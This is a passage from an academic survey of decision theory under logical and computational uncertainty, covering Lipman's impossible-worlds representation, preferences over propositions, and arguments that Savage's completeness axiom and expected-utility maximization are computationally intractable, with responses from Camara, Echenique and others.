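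Some of the added states are also absurd. Suppose the box holds 200 × 1 dollars, and someone who understands multiplication has not noticed that this is $200. To represent their uncertainty, a theorist has to include a state in which 200 × 1 is not 200. Nobody can describe such a state without contradiction, so the theorist has no obvious grounds for including some states of this kind and leaving out others.

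Lipman's remaining objection, perhaps the most important, concerns conditional preference. Savage's axioms apply to a person's ranking of acts given any event, and an enlarged set of states contains events that make no sense. Lipman imagines a choice between three envelopes and asks what someone should prefer on learning that envelope a holds $10 more than b, b holds $10 more than c, and c holds $10 more than a.

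### Impossible worlds derived from choices

Lipman starts with the states that are truly possible and derives the impossible ones from the person's choices, much as Savage derived probabilities.

The model starts with a stock of pieces of information, which may be sentences or formulas. Some collections of these pieces are consistent, and any part of a consistent collection is also consistent. A true state is a consistent collection that would become inconsistent if any other piece from the stock were added. Suppose the stock consists of "it is raining", "it is not raining" and "it is raining or it is not". Six collections are consistent, including the empty one, which represents having learned nothing. The two true states each contain the third sentence and one of the other two.

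As in Savage, acts are functions from the true states to amounts of money. But Lipman starts with a separate ranking of acts for every consistent collection that the person might learn, rather than Savage's single ranking. Each ranking records how the person would choose after thinking the information over, however they reason. Since only consistent collections count, the person never has to say what they would prefer given the contradictory information about the envelopes.

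Two collections are logically equivalent if they hold in the same true states. Under ordinary expected utility, they must lead to the same ranking. The person Lipman describes may respond to them differently, and Lipman says that this person *recognizes* the equivalence only if the two rankings are the same. He then calls a collection I at least as informative as a collection J if the person recognizes I as equivalent to J, or to I and J together. In the second case, J adds nothing for someone who already has I.

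The last step is to add impossible worlds to the true states until two collections hold in exactly the same states if, and only if, the person recognizes them as equivalent. Every act f also needs a consequence in each of the added states. If f* is the act extended in this way, the representation is that, given information I,

the person prefers g to f exactly when Σ μ(s)·U(f*(s)) < Σ μ(s)·U(g*(s)),

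where the sums run over all the states, possible or not, in which everything in I is true. Lipman also requires that the true states that fit I have positive probability between them, except when I leaves the person indifferent between all acts. Without this requirement, a theorist could put all the probability on impossible worlds and represent almost anything.

Lipman assumes that there are finitely many true states and finitely many different rankings. Under these assumptions, a representation exists only if two conditions hold:

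- For each collection I, numbers can express the ranking given I, with higher numbers for preferred acts. (Collections that leave the person indifferent between all acts are exempt.)
- "At least as informative as" is transitive, and I is at least as informative as J exactly when it is at least as informative as each single item in J.

These conditions are also sufficient if either of two further conditions holds, though neither is necessary. The first is that the stock contains at least one contradiction. The second, weak state independence, concerns information that the person recognizes as equivalent to one true state. It requires a single utility scale, covering all the real numbers, such that, given any such information, the person either is indifferent between all acts or ranks them by the utility of what each act yields in that state.

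### The digit bet in Lipman's model

Suppose the stock contains one sentence, D, which gives the true 10,000th digit of √2, and the box in fact holds $200. The person may have learned either nothing or D. These two collections are logically equivalent because D is true in the only true state. But a person who has learned nothing may prefer the $100, and then prefer the box after learning D. This person does not recognize the equivalence, so the representation must contain a state in which D is not true.

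Suppose the box is empty in that state, the true state has probability 0.4, and utility equals dollars. Before learning D, the person values the box at 0.4 × $200 = $80 and takes the $100. After learning D, only the true state remains, so the box is worth $200 and they take it. Someone who initially values the box at $180 would choose it over $100 both before and after learning D. If the alternative were $190, they would take the money before learning D and the box afterward, which would reveal their initial doubt.

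However, the choices do not imply a probability of 0.4, because Lipman puts no restriction on what an act yields in an impossible world. The same choices fit a probability of 0.9 for the true state if the box brings a debt of $1,000 in the other state, since 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 80. Unlike in Savage's theorem, the probabilities are not unique, and neither are the added states.

As in Savage's own framework, the box and a plain gift of $200 are still the same act. Nobody would take $100 over the gift, but many people might take the $100 over the box. The model covers the digit bet only if the gift is not also on offer. To fix this, Lipman suggests defining acts on pieces of information instead of states.

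Lipman acknowledges a further limitation that matters more for hard computation, which is that his conditions exclude people who have a fixed amount of time to compute. Suppose a person has time to work out only one digit of √2 beyond those they are given. They can find the 9,999th digit from the first 9,998, and the 10,000th from the first 9,999. But they can't find the 10,000th from the first 9,998, so "at least as informative as" is not transitive for them. The conditions also exclude people who learn more from two facts together than from each alone, although much of mathematics consists of combining facts. The theorem still covers people who miss logical equivalences in a stable way.

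### Perfect logic and beliefs that do not add up

Lipman also applies the theorem to people who recognize every logical equivalence. If the stock has a sentence for every set of true states, the added states these people need are, with one trivial exception, overlaps of true states, which contain only what several true states have in common. In the three-horse race, the overlap of "B wins" and "C wins" is a state in which "B or C wins" is true but neither "B wins" nor "C wins" is. This state is incomplete but not contradictory.

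The table uses this state for the four bets that illustrated P2, Savage's sure-thing principle. The probabilities are made up. In the incomplete state, each bet pays the lower of its payouts for a B win and a C win.

| Bet | A wins (0.3) | B wins (0.1) | C wins (0.1) | B or C wins, neither settled (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | $100 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $30 |
| g | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 | $10 |
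| f′ | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 | $40 |
| g′ | $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $70 |

The person prefers f to g but g′ to f′, which breaks P2, although they maximize expected utility on the four states. Their confidence is 0.1 in "B wins" and 0.1 in "C wins", but 0.7 in "B or C wins". Glenn Shafer developed a theory of such non-additive beliefs in the 1970s and showed that they are equivalent to ordinary probabilities on a larger set. In 1994 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved a similar result for decisions, which Lipman's theorem generalizes. Confidence in "B or C" can also be less than the sum of the confidences in B and in C. Cozic proves that it is never more than the sum if "or" works normally in the added states.

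Lipman points out that his theorem does not assume the sure-thing principle, and that enlarging the set of states can "rectify" failures of it. The added states are therefore poor evidence of faulty logic. The bettor in the table makes no logical mistake and is cautious because they don't know how to divide 0.7 between two horses, yet the representation still contains a state that could not exist.

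### Bets described in words

Two later theories adopt Lipman's remedy and start from descriptions. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) treat an act as a small program, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy 100 shares of IBM; otherwise buy Google". The states and consequences are part of the representation. A state may make a sentence and its negation both true, or neither. The box and a gift of $200 are now different programs, so a person can rank them differently. Blume and colleagues use this to explain framing effects, in which people respond differently to two descriptions of the same thing. In one experiment they cite, people would pay more for insurance that covered hospitalization for any disease or accident than for insurance that covered it for any reason.

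*Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2020) uses tickets that pay a fixed prize if at least one of the sentences listed on them is true. A person takes sentence A to imply sentence B if adding A to a ticket that lists B never makes the ticket more valuable to them. In the digit bet, adding "or if 1 + 1 = 2" to a ticket on "the digit is 3" makes it no more valuable to someone who knows that the 10,000th digit is 3, but does make it more valuable to someone who is unsure. The unsure person must therefore consider a state in which 1 + 1 = 2 and the digit is not 3.

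Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that if a person ranks tickets transitively and regards every ticket as at least as good as itself, then some set of states reproduces exactly the implications the person perceives. The set is not unique, but there is a largest one and, for finitely many sentences, also a smallest one. These conditions are weak, so we learn little from the existence of the states and more from which implications the person misses.

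They illustrate this with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiment about Linda, a fictional woman whose description suggests a political activist. Most subjects thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. They may have heard "bank teller" as "bank teller but not a feminist", or taken "and" to mean "either". The tickets can be used to distinguish these explanations. Under the first, people would pay more for a ticket on "bank teller and feminist" if "bank teller" were added to it, and under the second they would not.

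The tickets cannot be used to tell whether the error is in a person's logic or in their probabilities. In a 2021 version of the paper, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin suppose that someone gives "Linda is a feminist" a probability of 3/4, "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" 1/2 and "Linda is a bank teller" 1/4. One representation has ordinary probabilities but includes an impossible world, with probability 1/4, in which Linda is a bank teller and a feminist but not a bank teller. Another has only logically sound states, but the set of states in which she is a bank teller has probability 1/4, while the subset in which she is also a feminist has probability 1/2. They prove that, for a large class of behavior, each type of representation can explain whatever the other can.

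### Advice and prediction

Lipman's result keeps probability, utility and states, which economists know how to use, and it gives a reason for each added state. Theories of limited reasoning are often criticized for having people deal with their limits by solving an even harder problem, a regress Lipman had studied in 1991. His result avoids this criticism because, as in Savage's theorem, the person only chooses as if they had calculated expected utility.

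Because the representation only describes choices, it is of little use as advice. Whether a person prefers the $100 or the box, there are impossible worlds and probabilities for which that choice maximizes expected utility. Savage corrected his answers to Allais when they broke the sure-thing principle. In Lipman's model, the theorist adds a state instead, and the person has nothing to correct. To give advice, the representation would have to take its probabilities from somewhere other than the choice in question. Giving each digit a probability of one in ten would work, but that is ordinary expected utility on Hacking's worlds, and the theorem adds nothing to it.

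Prediction is more promising if something limits the added states. Suppose we require that the box hold either $0 or $200 in every state, and that utility equals dollars. Someone who takes the box over $150 but prefers $190 to the box must give the named digit a probability between 0.05 and 0.25. A second box that holds $200 only if the digit is the named one is worth between $10 and $50 to them, so they should choose $60 over it. Their choice could easily prove this prediction wrong, but the prediction depends on the restriction on states, which Lipman leaves out.

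Piermont and Zuazo-Garin derive a prediction of this kind for a voting experiment by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa. A subject and two computers vote on whether a color is red or blue, which are equally likely. If it is red, both computers vote red, and if it is blue, each votes blue with probability 2/3. The subject gets only a hint, which is right two times in three, and wins $20 if the majority vote is correct. The subject's vote matters only if the computers disagree, which can happen only when the color is blue, so voting blue is always best. About 80 percent of subjects failed to reason this way even after 40 rounds. On Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's account, these subjects consider impossible states in which the color is red and their vote decides the outcome. The account predicts that they will value a bet that pays if the color is blue or their vote decides more than a bet that pays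 only if the color is blue, but not after they see that the computers have split.

Predicting choices in a new problem also requires a theory of which inferences people miss. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) offers one for Kakuro, a number puzzle in which the digits in each row and column must add up to given totals. In the model, a solver uses what they know about one cell to estimate others in its row and column, but partly neglects how those estimates depend on one another. This one mechanism produces both missed logical consequences and mistakes about probability. It also predicts which puzzles people will find harder and which hints will help most.

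### Moving uncertainty into the states

Adding states to the digit bet follows a general strategy of turning whatever a person is unsure about into uncertainty about the state. Bradley and Drechsler (2014), in *Types of Uncertainty*, argue that this is often possible but makes the uncertainty more severe. By severity they mean how hard it is to reach a judgment. Uncertainty is mild if a person can settle on a precise probability, and severe if they can only give a partial or imprecise one. Severity depends on how much relevant information the person has, how coherent it is, and how skilled they are at drawing inferences, so a lack of computing power can make uncertainty more severe.

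Bradley and Drechsler give the example of a person who knows that it is raining but not whether an umbrella will keep them dry. Savage's acts have a definite consequence in each state, so the states must also specify things like the wind and any holes in the umbrella. The person may be unable to list everything that matters, but could instead define a state by what each act would lead to, as in "if I took the umbrella, I would stay dry". This shortens the description, but the person may have no idea how probable such a state is. Similarly, someone who suspects that they have overlooked a possibility can add a catch-all state for "anything else", but they don't know what their acts would lead to in it or what probability to give it. Bradley and Drechsler compare this with sweeping dirt from under one part of a carpet to another, where it forms a bigger mound.

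They argue for this pattern type by type and have no measure of total uncertainty, so it is not a general law. The digit bet shows that the drawback can be small. Once the ten digits are states, a person has an obvious probability for each, because nothing they know favors one digit over another. The ten-item knapsack fits the pattern better. Its 1,024 states are easy to list, but the values and weights give the person some evidence about which items belong in the best set, and they don't know how strong it is. If they can only say that the chance that item 8 belongs there is between 0.2 and 0.6, the security on item 8 is worth somewhere between 20 and 60 cents to them. They may then neither have a preference between the security and 40 cents in cash nor be indifferent. That violates P1, the axiom that the ranking is complete. Economists call severe uncertainty about facts "ambiguity", and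 in experiments on it, many people's choices do not fit any single probability measure.

### Preferences over propositions

Lipman's objection about the number of acts also applies to Savage's theory. Savage requires a person to rank all acts, including one that leads to a nuclear war if it rains and an alien invasion if it does not, even if the person is certain that nothing they could do would have these effects. The mathematician Ethan Bolker objected that it is unreasonable to ask people for preferences about things they believe can't happen.

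Bolker and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed an alternative in the 1960s. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory there is no division into states, acts and consequences. A person has preferences over propositions, which can be about the world or about what they themselves will do, and "I take the box" is one of them. The propositions form a Boolean algebra: for any two of them, the algebra also contains "both", "at least one" and the negation of each. It need not contain every combination of a state and a consequence. For two propositions A and B that can't both be true, the desirability V obeys the rule

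V(A or B) = [P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose a person thinks there is a 5 percent chance that they will take the box and find it empty, and a 45 percent chance that they will take it and find $200. The desirability of taking the box is then (0.05 × 0 + 0.45 × 200) / 0.5 = 180, the same as in Savage's calculation. The person does not have to consider the act with the aliens, because they can leave such propositions out of the algebra. The drawback is that preferences no longer determine a single probability measure, except in special cases.

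The Jeffrey-Bolker theory still assumes logical omniscience. As Piermont and Zuazo-Garin explain, logicians obtain a Boolean algebra from a language by treating all logically equivalent sentences as one element. Contradictions all become the same element, which has probability zero and no place in the preference ranking. Suppose the named digit is 7 and the true one is 3. If the algebra includes mathematics, "I take the box and it is empty" is a contradiction, and the box is worth exactly $200. The theorist can avoid this by treating "the digit is 7" as one of Garber's atoms, but Savage's framework allows the same device, with the same limits. So although people can leave out of the algebra what they believe to be impossible, they can't include something that is impossible without their knowing it.

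## Ranking every option when there are too many to compare

Savage and Jeffrey both assume that a person can rank whatever options they consider. In their first argument against Savage's framework, Bossaerts and colleagues claim that building the complete ranking of acts that P1 requires takes more comparisons than a brain could make, and that finding the top-ranked act can be NP-hard. They conclude that P1 is implausible for any real chooser, human or machine. If P1 fails, the representation theorem no longer applies, and an observer may no longer be able to infer a person's probabilities from their choices.

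### Counting the comparisons

Bossaerts and colleagues give the example of a person who chooses among ten goods on a limited budget. Ten goods form 1,024 subsets, and Bossaerts and colleagues write that ranking them would take up to 102,247,563 pairwise comparisons. A typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 different items, and they expect everyday decisions to involve more than 86 billion comparisons, the number of neurons in the brain.

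But 102,247,563 is the number of ways to rank ten things when ties are allowed, not the number of pairs to compare. Three things, for example, have thirteen such rankings (six without ties, six with one tie and one in which all three are tied) but only three pairs. The 1,024 subsets have 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 pairs. A person with transitive preferences can skip most of these, because putting A above B and B above C settles how A compares with C. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, ranks 1,024 things in at most 9,217 comparisons, and no method can guarantee fewer than about 8,770. Finding only the best one takes 1,023 comparisons.

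In another respect the figure is far too low, because P1 requires a ranking of every function from states to consequences. The knapsack bet has 1,024 states, and Bossaerts and colleagues use 11 consequences, from $0 to $10. That gives 11¹⁰²⁴ acts, a number with 1,067 digits. Only 120 acts are actually on offer, one for each way of choosing three securities out of ten. Bossaerts and colleagues call these concrete acts. A person could rank 120 options in an afternoon but could never list all the acts P1 covers. The argument therefore depends on whether someone can have a ranking of acts without listing them.

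### A ranking in a formula

A short formula can rank an enormous number of options. In the knapsack problem, the rule "the set with the higher total value is better" ranks every subset, and a person needs only the list of item values to apply it. Sixty items have more than a billion billion subsets, but comparing any two takes at most 118 additions. The ranking is complete and transitive because it orders subsets by a single number, their total value.

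Savage's theorem gives everyone who obeys his axioms a formula of this kind, made up of the probabilities μ and the utilities U. Bossaerts and colleagues ask how a person could store such large rankings and rebuild them whenever new information arrives. A person who has μ and U in some compact form doesn't have to do either, since changing a few probabilities changes the whole ranking. *Limited Computational Resources Favor Rationality* supports this reply by showing that, among rules that pick one option from every subset of a finite collection, those that need the least memory and computing power are exactly the rationalizable ones. Under a rationalizable rule, an option chosen from a set is also chosen from every smaller set that contains it.

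A formula doesn't help when an act is easy to describe but hard to evaluate. For example, a ticket might pay $100 if a series of fair coin tosses, with heads read as "true" and tails as "false", satisfies every clause of a given 3-SAT problem. Every series of tosses has a positive probability, so the ticket is better than nothing exactly when the clauses can all be true together. Someone who could always compare such a ticket with nothing could therefore solve 3-SAT, even though there are only two options to compare. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara 2021) gives a business example, in which a holding company obscures its prospects by telling investors that profits will be high if a certain travelling salesman problem has a route of a given length.

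One response is to let P1 fail for acts like these. In *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty*, Valenzuela-Stookey (2020) measures the complexity of an act by the number of groups into which its consequences divide the states. In this model, a person can rank simple acts, but can place a complex act only by finding simple acts that are at least as good in every state, or at least as bad in every state. Suppose a fund will pay between $40 and $60, depending on thousands of details. The person can tell that it is at least as good as $40 and no better than $60, but may be unable to rank it against $50. This is a plausible account of complicated investments and insurance policies. It helps little with the digit bet, because the box has only two possible payouts, which makes it about as simple as an uncertain act can be.

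The other difficulty is finding the best option. Suppose a person ranks knapsacks by total value and, after some searching, settles on items 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8, worth 372. If someone showed them only that set and items 2, 5 and 8, worth 375, they would take the second. Their ranking of pairs obeys P1, but their choice from all the sets does not match it because the best set is hard to compute. Savage needed choices to match the ranking, because he treated preference as something an observer could see in a person's choices.

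### Choosing as if one had calculated

The usual defence is that Savage never claimed that people calculate. In a 1948 paper, Savage and the economist Milton Friedman compared a person who maximizes expected utility to an expert billiard player. You can predict the player's shots well by supposing that he knows the laws of mechanics and instantly works out the angles. He doesn't actually do this, but his shots must come close to what the formulas give, or he wouldn't be an expert. The cognitive scientists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford made the same point about birds, which fly without knowing any aerodynamics.

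Bossaerts and colleagues call this "a false defense". If a person's choices always agree with the results of an intractable computation, then something has solved the problem, so it was not intractable. They draw on *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014), which distinguishes five possible meanings of "as if" and argues that none of them avoids this difficulty.

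One reading is that the choices come from a physical process that is not a computation. Some researchers have claimed that soap films quickly find the shortest network joining a set of points, which is an NP-hard problem. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that such claims have never held up, and that nothing about a bird's flight suggests it solves an intractable problem. Another reading is that people use unconscious processes that look nothing like probability theory, but the hardness results cover neural networks as well as step-by-step programs. A third is that evolution or long practice did the computing in advance. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* examines three theories of this type and finds that each moves the intractable problem from the mind to evolution without removing it.

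The remaining readings are that people use rules of thumb or that they approximate. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, object to the common practice of proposing an intractable model and then saying that people compute it with rules of thumb. A rule of thumb that always found the best way to fill the knapsack would be a fast algorithm for the problem, and no one has found one. A rule that sometimes misses the best way cannot explain choices that are always the best, and if people's choices are not always the best, the model is wrong. They recommend revising the model until it is tractable.

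The billiard analogy is weaker than it looks, because working out the angles of a shot takes few steps, and practice on some shots helps with others. Van Rooij and colleagues overstate one premise when they write that every algorithm for an NP-hard problem takes exponential time, which the 3-SAT algorithm of 2026 has shown to be false. But their argument needs only the weaker assumption that no algorithm for such a problem always runs in polynomial time.

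A better objection is that hardness concerns how the work grows as problems get longer, while every actual choice has a fixed size. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) notes that an algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is much faster in practice than one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, although only the second runs in polynomial time. For an input of length 60, the first takes about one step, and the second takes a number of steps that is almost 18,000 digits long. Aaronson adds that such cases are rare, and that polynomial time has usually turned out to mean "efficient in practice".

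Camara makes the objection precise. For any finite collection of menus, a tractable rule can choose the best option from each one by looking it up in a stored table, and use a simpler method for all other menus. So an observer who sees only finitely many choices can't prove that the chooser has solved an intractable problem.

The knapsack problem is NP-hard, but it doesn't follow that nobody could choose the best of these ten-item knapsacks, because the answers could be stored in a table. Such a table is still not a believable account of how people choose. If values and weights are whole numbers from 1 to 100, there are 10⁴⁰ different ten-item problems, even with a fixed weight limit. Someone who reliably found the best set in unfamiliar problems would need a method, and no fast method is known for long enough problems. In experiments, people often miss the best set even with ten or twelve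 items.

### What a record of purchases can show

Another part of the "as if" defence, which Savage's critics tend to overlook, is that maximizing *some* utility function is a much weaker requirement than maximizing a particular one. A theorem about shoppers shows how large the difference is.

In economics, consumer theory assumes that a shopper buys the affordable bundle of goods with the highest utility. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2015), in *Consumer Choice as Constrained Imitation*, remark that, read literally, this requires the consumer to solve a very complex problem. When goods come in whole units, the shopper's problem includes the knapsack problem, with prices as weights. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010), in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, asked what would change if economists allowed only utility functions that are easy to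 maximize. They proved that nothing observable would change, because any set of purchases consistent with maximizing some utility function is also consistent with maximizing one that the shopper can maximize in strongly polynomial time, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps depends on how many numbers the problem contains and not on how many digits they have.

A simplified case shows why this is possible. Suppose an observer has records of three shopping trips. On Monday the shopper bought bundle A and could have afforded B or C. On Tuesday, at other prices, the shopper bought B and could have afforded C but not A. On Wednesday the shopper bought C and could not have afforded A or B. The observer can give A a utility of 3, B 2, C 1 and everything else 0. With these numbers, the shopper maximized utility on all three days. Maximizing this function on a new day is also easy, because one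 only has to check which of the three bundles are affordable. If the shopper had bought A on one day when B was affordable, and B on another day when A was affordable, no such numbers would fit.

This function is absurd as a description of anyone's tastes, since it gives no value to bundles the shopper has never bought. Economists usually want more goods to be better than fewer, and satisfying that condition takes more work, but the general lesson still holds. *Complexity and economics* (2011), a short version of the work, points out that the hardness results assume a person with an explicit utility function, whereas the theory assumes only that some utility function fits the behaviour.

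If so, we need to qualify the claim that choosing as if one had solved a problem amounts to solving it. The shopper's choices solve the easy problem that the observer constructed, but don't necessarily solve a hard one.

The knapsack task removes this freedom because the experimenter has fixed the values of the items and pays accordingly. A person who submits items 1 to 5 has maximized some function, such as one that ranks this set above all others, but has earned less than they could have. The theorem also doesn't help someone who already has goals and wants advice on how to meet them, because it shows only that other goals would fit what they did.

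### Many decisions at once

Camara seems to reach the opposite conclusion. An investor picks one of several lotteries for each of many assets, and any combination is allowed. Camara calls the set of possible combinations a product menu. The result is a list of incomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, one from each asset. The lotteries may depend on the same events, so one asset may pay exactly when another does not.

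Camara calls choices rational if they maximize the expected value of some continuous utility function, and tractable if an algorithm can make them in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the menu's description. Choices are symmetric if it makes no difference which asset an income comes from. The theorem is that if P ≠ NP and a person's choices have all three properties, then their utility function has the form

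u(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

On product menus, someone with such a function can decide about each asset without looking at the others. In Camara's model, this is the only way to maximize expected utility quickly on every menu. Many experiments have found that people decide this way. Economists call it narrow choice bracketing and usually regard it as a mistake.

The proof turns hard problems into menus. MAX 2-SAT is the problem of setting each variable to true or false so that as many clauses as possible are true, where each clause involves two variables. This is NP-hard, although deciding whether *all* the clauses can be true is easy. Take two variables, v and w, and three clauses, and let a fair three-sided die pick one clause. An asset pays 1 if its variable makes that clause true.

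| Option | Die picks "v or w" | Die picks "not v, or w" | Die picks "not v, or not w" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset 1, "v is true" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Asset 1, "v is false" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Asset 2, "w is true" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Asset 2, "w is false" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the investor needs only one asset to pay, so utility is the highest income from any one asset. Choosing "v is false" and "w is true" then pays no matter what the die picks, and every other combination pays two times in three. Each combination's chance of paying equals the share of clauses it makes true. With sixty variables there would be 2⁶⁰ combinations, and an investor who always found the best one would be solving MAX 2-SAT. Camara shows that a similar construction works for every symmetric utility function that is not a sum.

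An investor who cares only about total income must then have a utility function that is linear in the total. Such an investor is risk-neutral and values an even chance of $100 as highly as $50 for certain. Economists routinely assume that investors dislike risk and also maximize expected utility, but if P ≠ NP, no algorithm can quickly make those investors' choices on all product menus. Real investors may never meet menus built out of logical clauses, and Camara accepts in *Tractable Choice* that expected utility could be tractable on a narrower range of menus, but economists ought to check that it is. Camara complains that the profession insists on rational choices in its models but is less diligent about whether anyone could make them.

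Without symmetry, Camara derives a looser pattern called dynamic choice bracketing. For example, a person may plan which sunscreen and which winter coat to buy for each place they could live before choosing the place. The proof assumes that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in subexponential time, even with some help prepared in advance for each input length. The 2026 algorithm solves it that fast without any help, so the assumption is false, though the result might still follow from a weaker one. The theorem about symmetric choices assumes only P ≠ NP and is unaffected.

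The theorems about shoppers and investors are compatible because they start from different information.

| | Echenique and colleagues | Camara |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Bundles of goods, with no risk | Lotteries with many results at once |
| What the observer knows | A finite list of purchases | The choice from every pair of lotteries and from every product menu |
| Utility function | Any function that fits the list | The one that the choices from pairs reveal |
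| Unproved assumption | None | P ≠ NP |

A finite list of purchases is consistent with many utility functions, at least one of which is easy to maximize. Choices from all pairs of lotteries determine the utility function except for its zero and unit, and that function may be hard to maximize on larger menus. Camara's point about stored tables is consistent with both theorems, since it implies that tractability never restricts a person's choices on a finite set of menus.

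Camara's setting is closer to Savage's framework, because P1 concerns all acts, not just those an observer has seen someone choose. Camara's theorem takes probabilities as given, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, while an earlier version, in *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara 2020), was about choice under uncertainty. The difficulty carries over to Savage in any case, because his states can include the rolls of a die, and a person who thinks its sides equally likely faces the same menus and clauses.

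### Settling for nearly the best

People might maximize expected utility only approximately. Bossaerts and colleagues reply that, for many problems, finding a nearly optimal solution in polynomial time is as hard as finding the best one. This is true, but the knapsack problem is an exception.

A simple way to approximate the best set is to round every value in the ten-item problem down to a multiple of ten, so that 141 becomes 140 and 59 becomes 50, and then drop the final zeros. The item values now add up to 80, so a table with a row for each item and a column for each total from 0 to 80 has 810 entries. It can record the lowest weight at which each total is possible. The best set has three items and is worth 375. Since each item loses less than 10 in the rounding, the set that this method finds must be worth more than 375 − 30 = 345. In fact, it finds items 2, 5 and 8.

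To get within a fraction ε of the maximum with n items, one rounds the values to multiples of ε/n times the largest value. The table then has at most about n³/ε entries, however many digits the original values had. For sixty items and an error of one percent, that is about 22 million entries, which a laptop can fill in seconds. The simpler method of taking items in order of value per unit of weight gets 86 percent of the maximum in the ten-item example.

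This weakens the argument of Bossaerts and colleagues where the payoff is the value of the knapsack, but it doesn't affect their bet on the ten securities. A person who bought securities on three of the five items in the set worth 372 would earn at most $1, while someone who filled the knapsack correctly would earn $3.

Calling an approximate choice "within one percent of the best" also has no meaning in Savage's theory until someone chooses a zero point for utility, because adding a constant to every utility changes no preference. The set worth 372 achieves more than 99 percent of the maximum of 375. If the person has to pay a fixed fee of 370 either way, the two sets are worth 2 and 5, and the same choice achieves only 40 percent of the maximum. Savage's theory treats these two descriptions as equivalent.

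Other problems are hard to approximate even with a natural baseline. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a group of mutual friends even one percent as large as the largest in the network. For 3-SAT problems with three different variables in each clause, setting every variable by a coin toss makes seven eighths of the clauses true on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any larger fraction of the maximum is NP-hard.

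Many sharper limits used to depend on a further assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a list of constraints on pairs of variables, in which the value of either variable in a pair determines the value of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which almost all the constraints can hold at once from games in which almost none can. OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture in October 2026, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*.

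The limits that mathematicians had derived from the conjecture are now theorems. For MAX 2-SAT, the problem behind Camara's investor, a known algorithm guarantees about 94 percent of the maximum, and guaranteeing more is NP-hard. The figure is about 88 percent for dividing people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite sides. Prasad Raghavendra had shown in 2008 that, under the conjecture, one standard algorithm is the best possible for every problem of satisfying as many constraints of a given type as one can. All these limits now rule out fast algorithms assuming only that P ≠ NP.

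Some limits of this kind can be proved without Khot's conjecture. In August 2026 an OpenAI model proved one for the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a regular grid in n dimensions that is nearest to a given target. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, describes the result as hardness of approximation within a polynomial factor, which means it is hard even to find a grid point whose distance from the target is within some power of n times the smallest possible. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, singled out the result because its proof doesn't rely on any conjecture about unique games.

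Where approximation is possible, it may require giving up Savage's axioms. Camara imagines a person who can eat only one fruit before the rest spoil. An extended version of the example has a hundred kinds of fruit and a hundred-sided die. For each kind, the person can choose to get a whole fruit if the die shows 1, or 99 percent of a fruit if it shows that kind's number. Someone who decides about each kind separately always chooses the whole fruit and has a one in a hundred chance of eating, whereas always choosing the 99 percent option guarantees something to eat.

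Camara proves, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, that this is typical. For many goals, choices that are tractable and obey the expected utility axioms cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible result, while tractable rules that break the axioms can guarantee a half or two thirds. Some of these rules choose at random. In menus built from MAX 2-SAT, for example, tossing a coin for each asset makes each clause true with probability 3/4, so it achieves at least three quarters of the maximum on average. An observer would see the same person choose differently from the same menu on different days and conclude that they had no stable preferences.

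Savage advised people to correct choices that break the axioms. But a person with limited time who does this may end up much further from what they want than if they had left their choices inconsistent. This is a stronger objection to the norm than the one from intractability.

### Small worlds

Savage limited the scope of his theory from the start. In *The Foundations of Statistics* he contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first would have a person choose one plan for the rest of their life, with every contingency worked out in advance. Savage called this ridiculous and thought people could not even plan a picnic or play chess that way. Chess involves no chance and no hidden facts, so he was already describing computational uncertainty.

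Savage's solution was to apply the theory only to "small worlds", simplified decision problems that ignore most distinctions between states. In his example, a man called Jones is choosing between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his money. Owning the convertible is a consequence in the small world, but it would be an act in a larger world, because how much Jones enjoys the car depends on the weather, repairs and much else.

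The economist Ken Binmore made this restriction the centre of his book *Rational Decisions* (2009). He calls a world small if it is always possible to look before leaping, and he criticizes the belief that Savage's theory applies in all worlds, which he calls "Bayesianism". He explains why a person in a small world would obey the axioms. They could do most of their thinking before any evidence arrives, by imagining every piece of evidence that might turn up, asking themselves what they would believe after each, and revising conflicting answers until they all fit a single probability measure. Binmore argues that nobody could do this in a large world such as macroeconomics, so other theories are needed there.

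On this reading, Bossaerts and colleagues are right about the theory's limits but wrong to present them as a refutation. However, the number of states is a poor guide to whether a world is small. Choosing the three best of sixty independent securities is easy for someone who knows the chance that each will pay, although there are 2⁶⁰ states. The ten-item knapsack has only 1,024 states, but most people can't work through their options before choosing. If a world is small only when a person can work out everything that follows from what they know, then the knapsack and the digit bet are both outside Savage's theory by definition.

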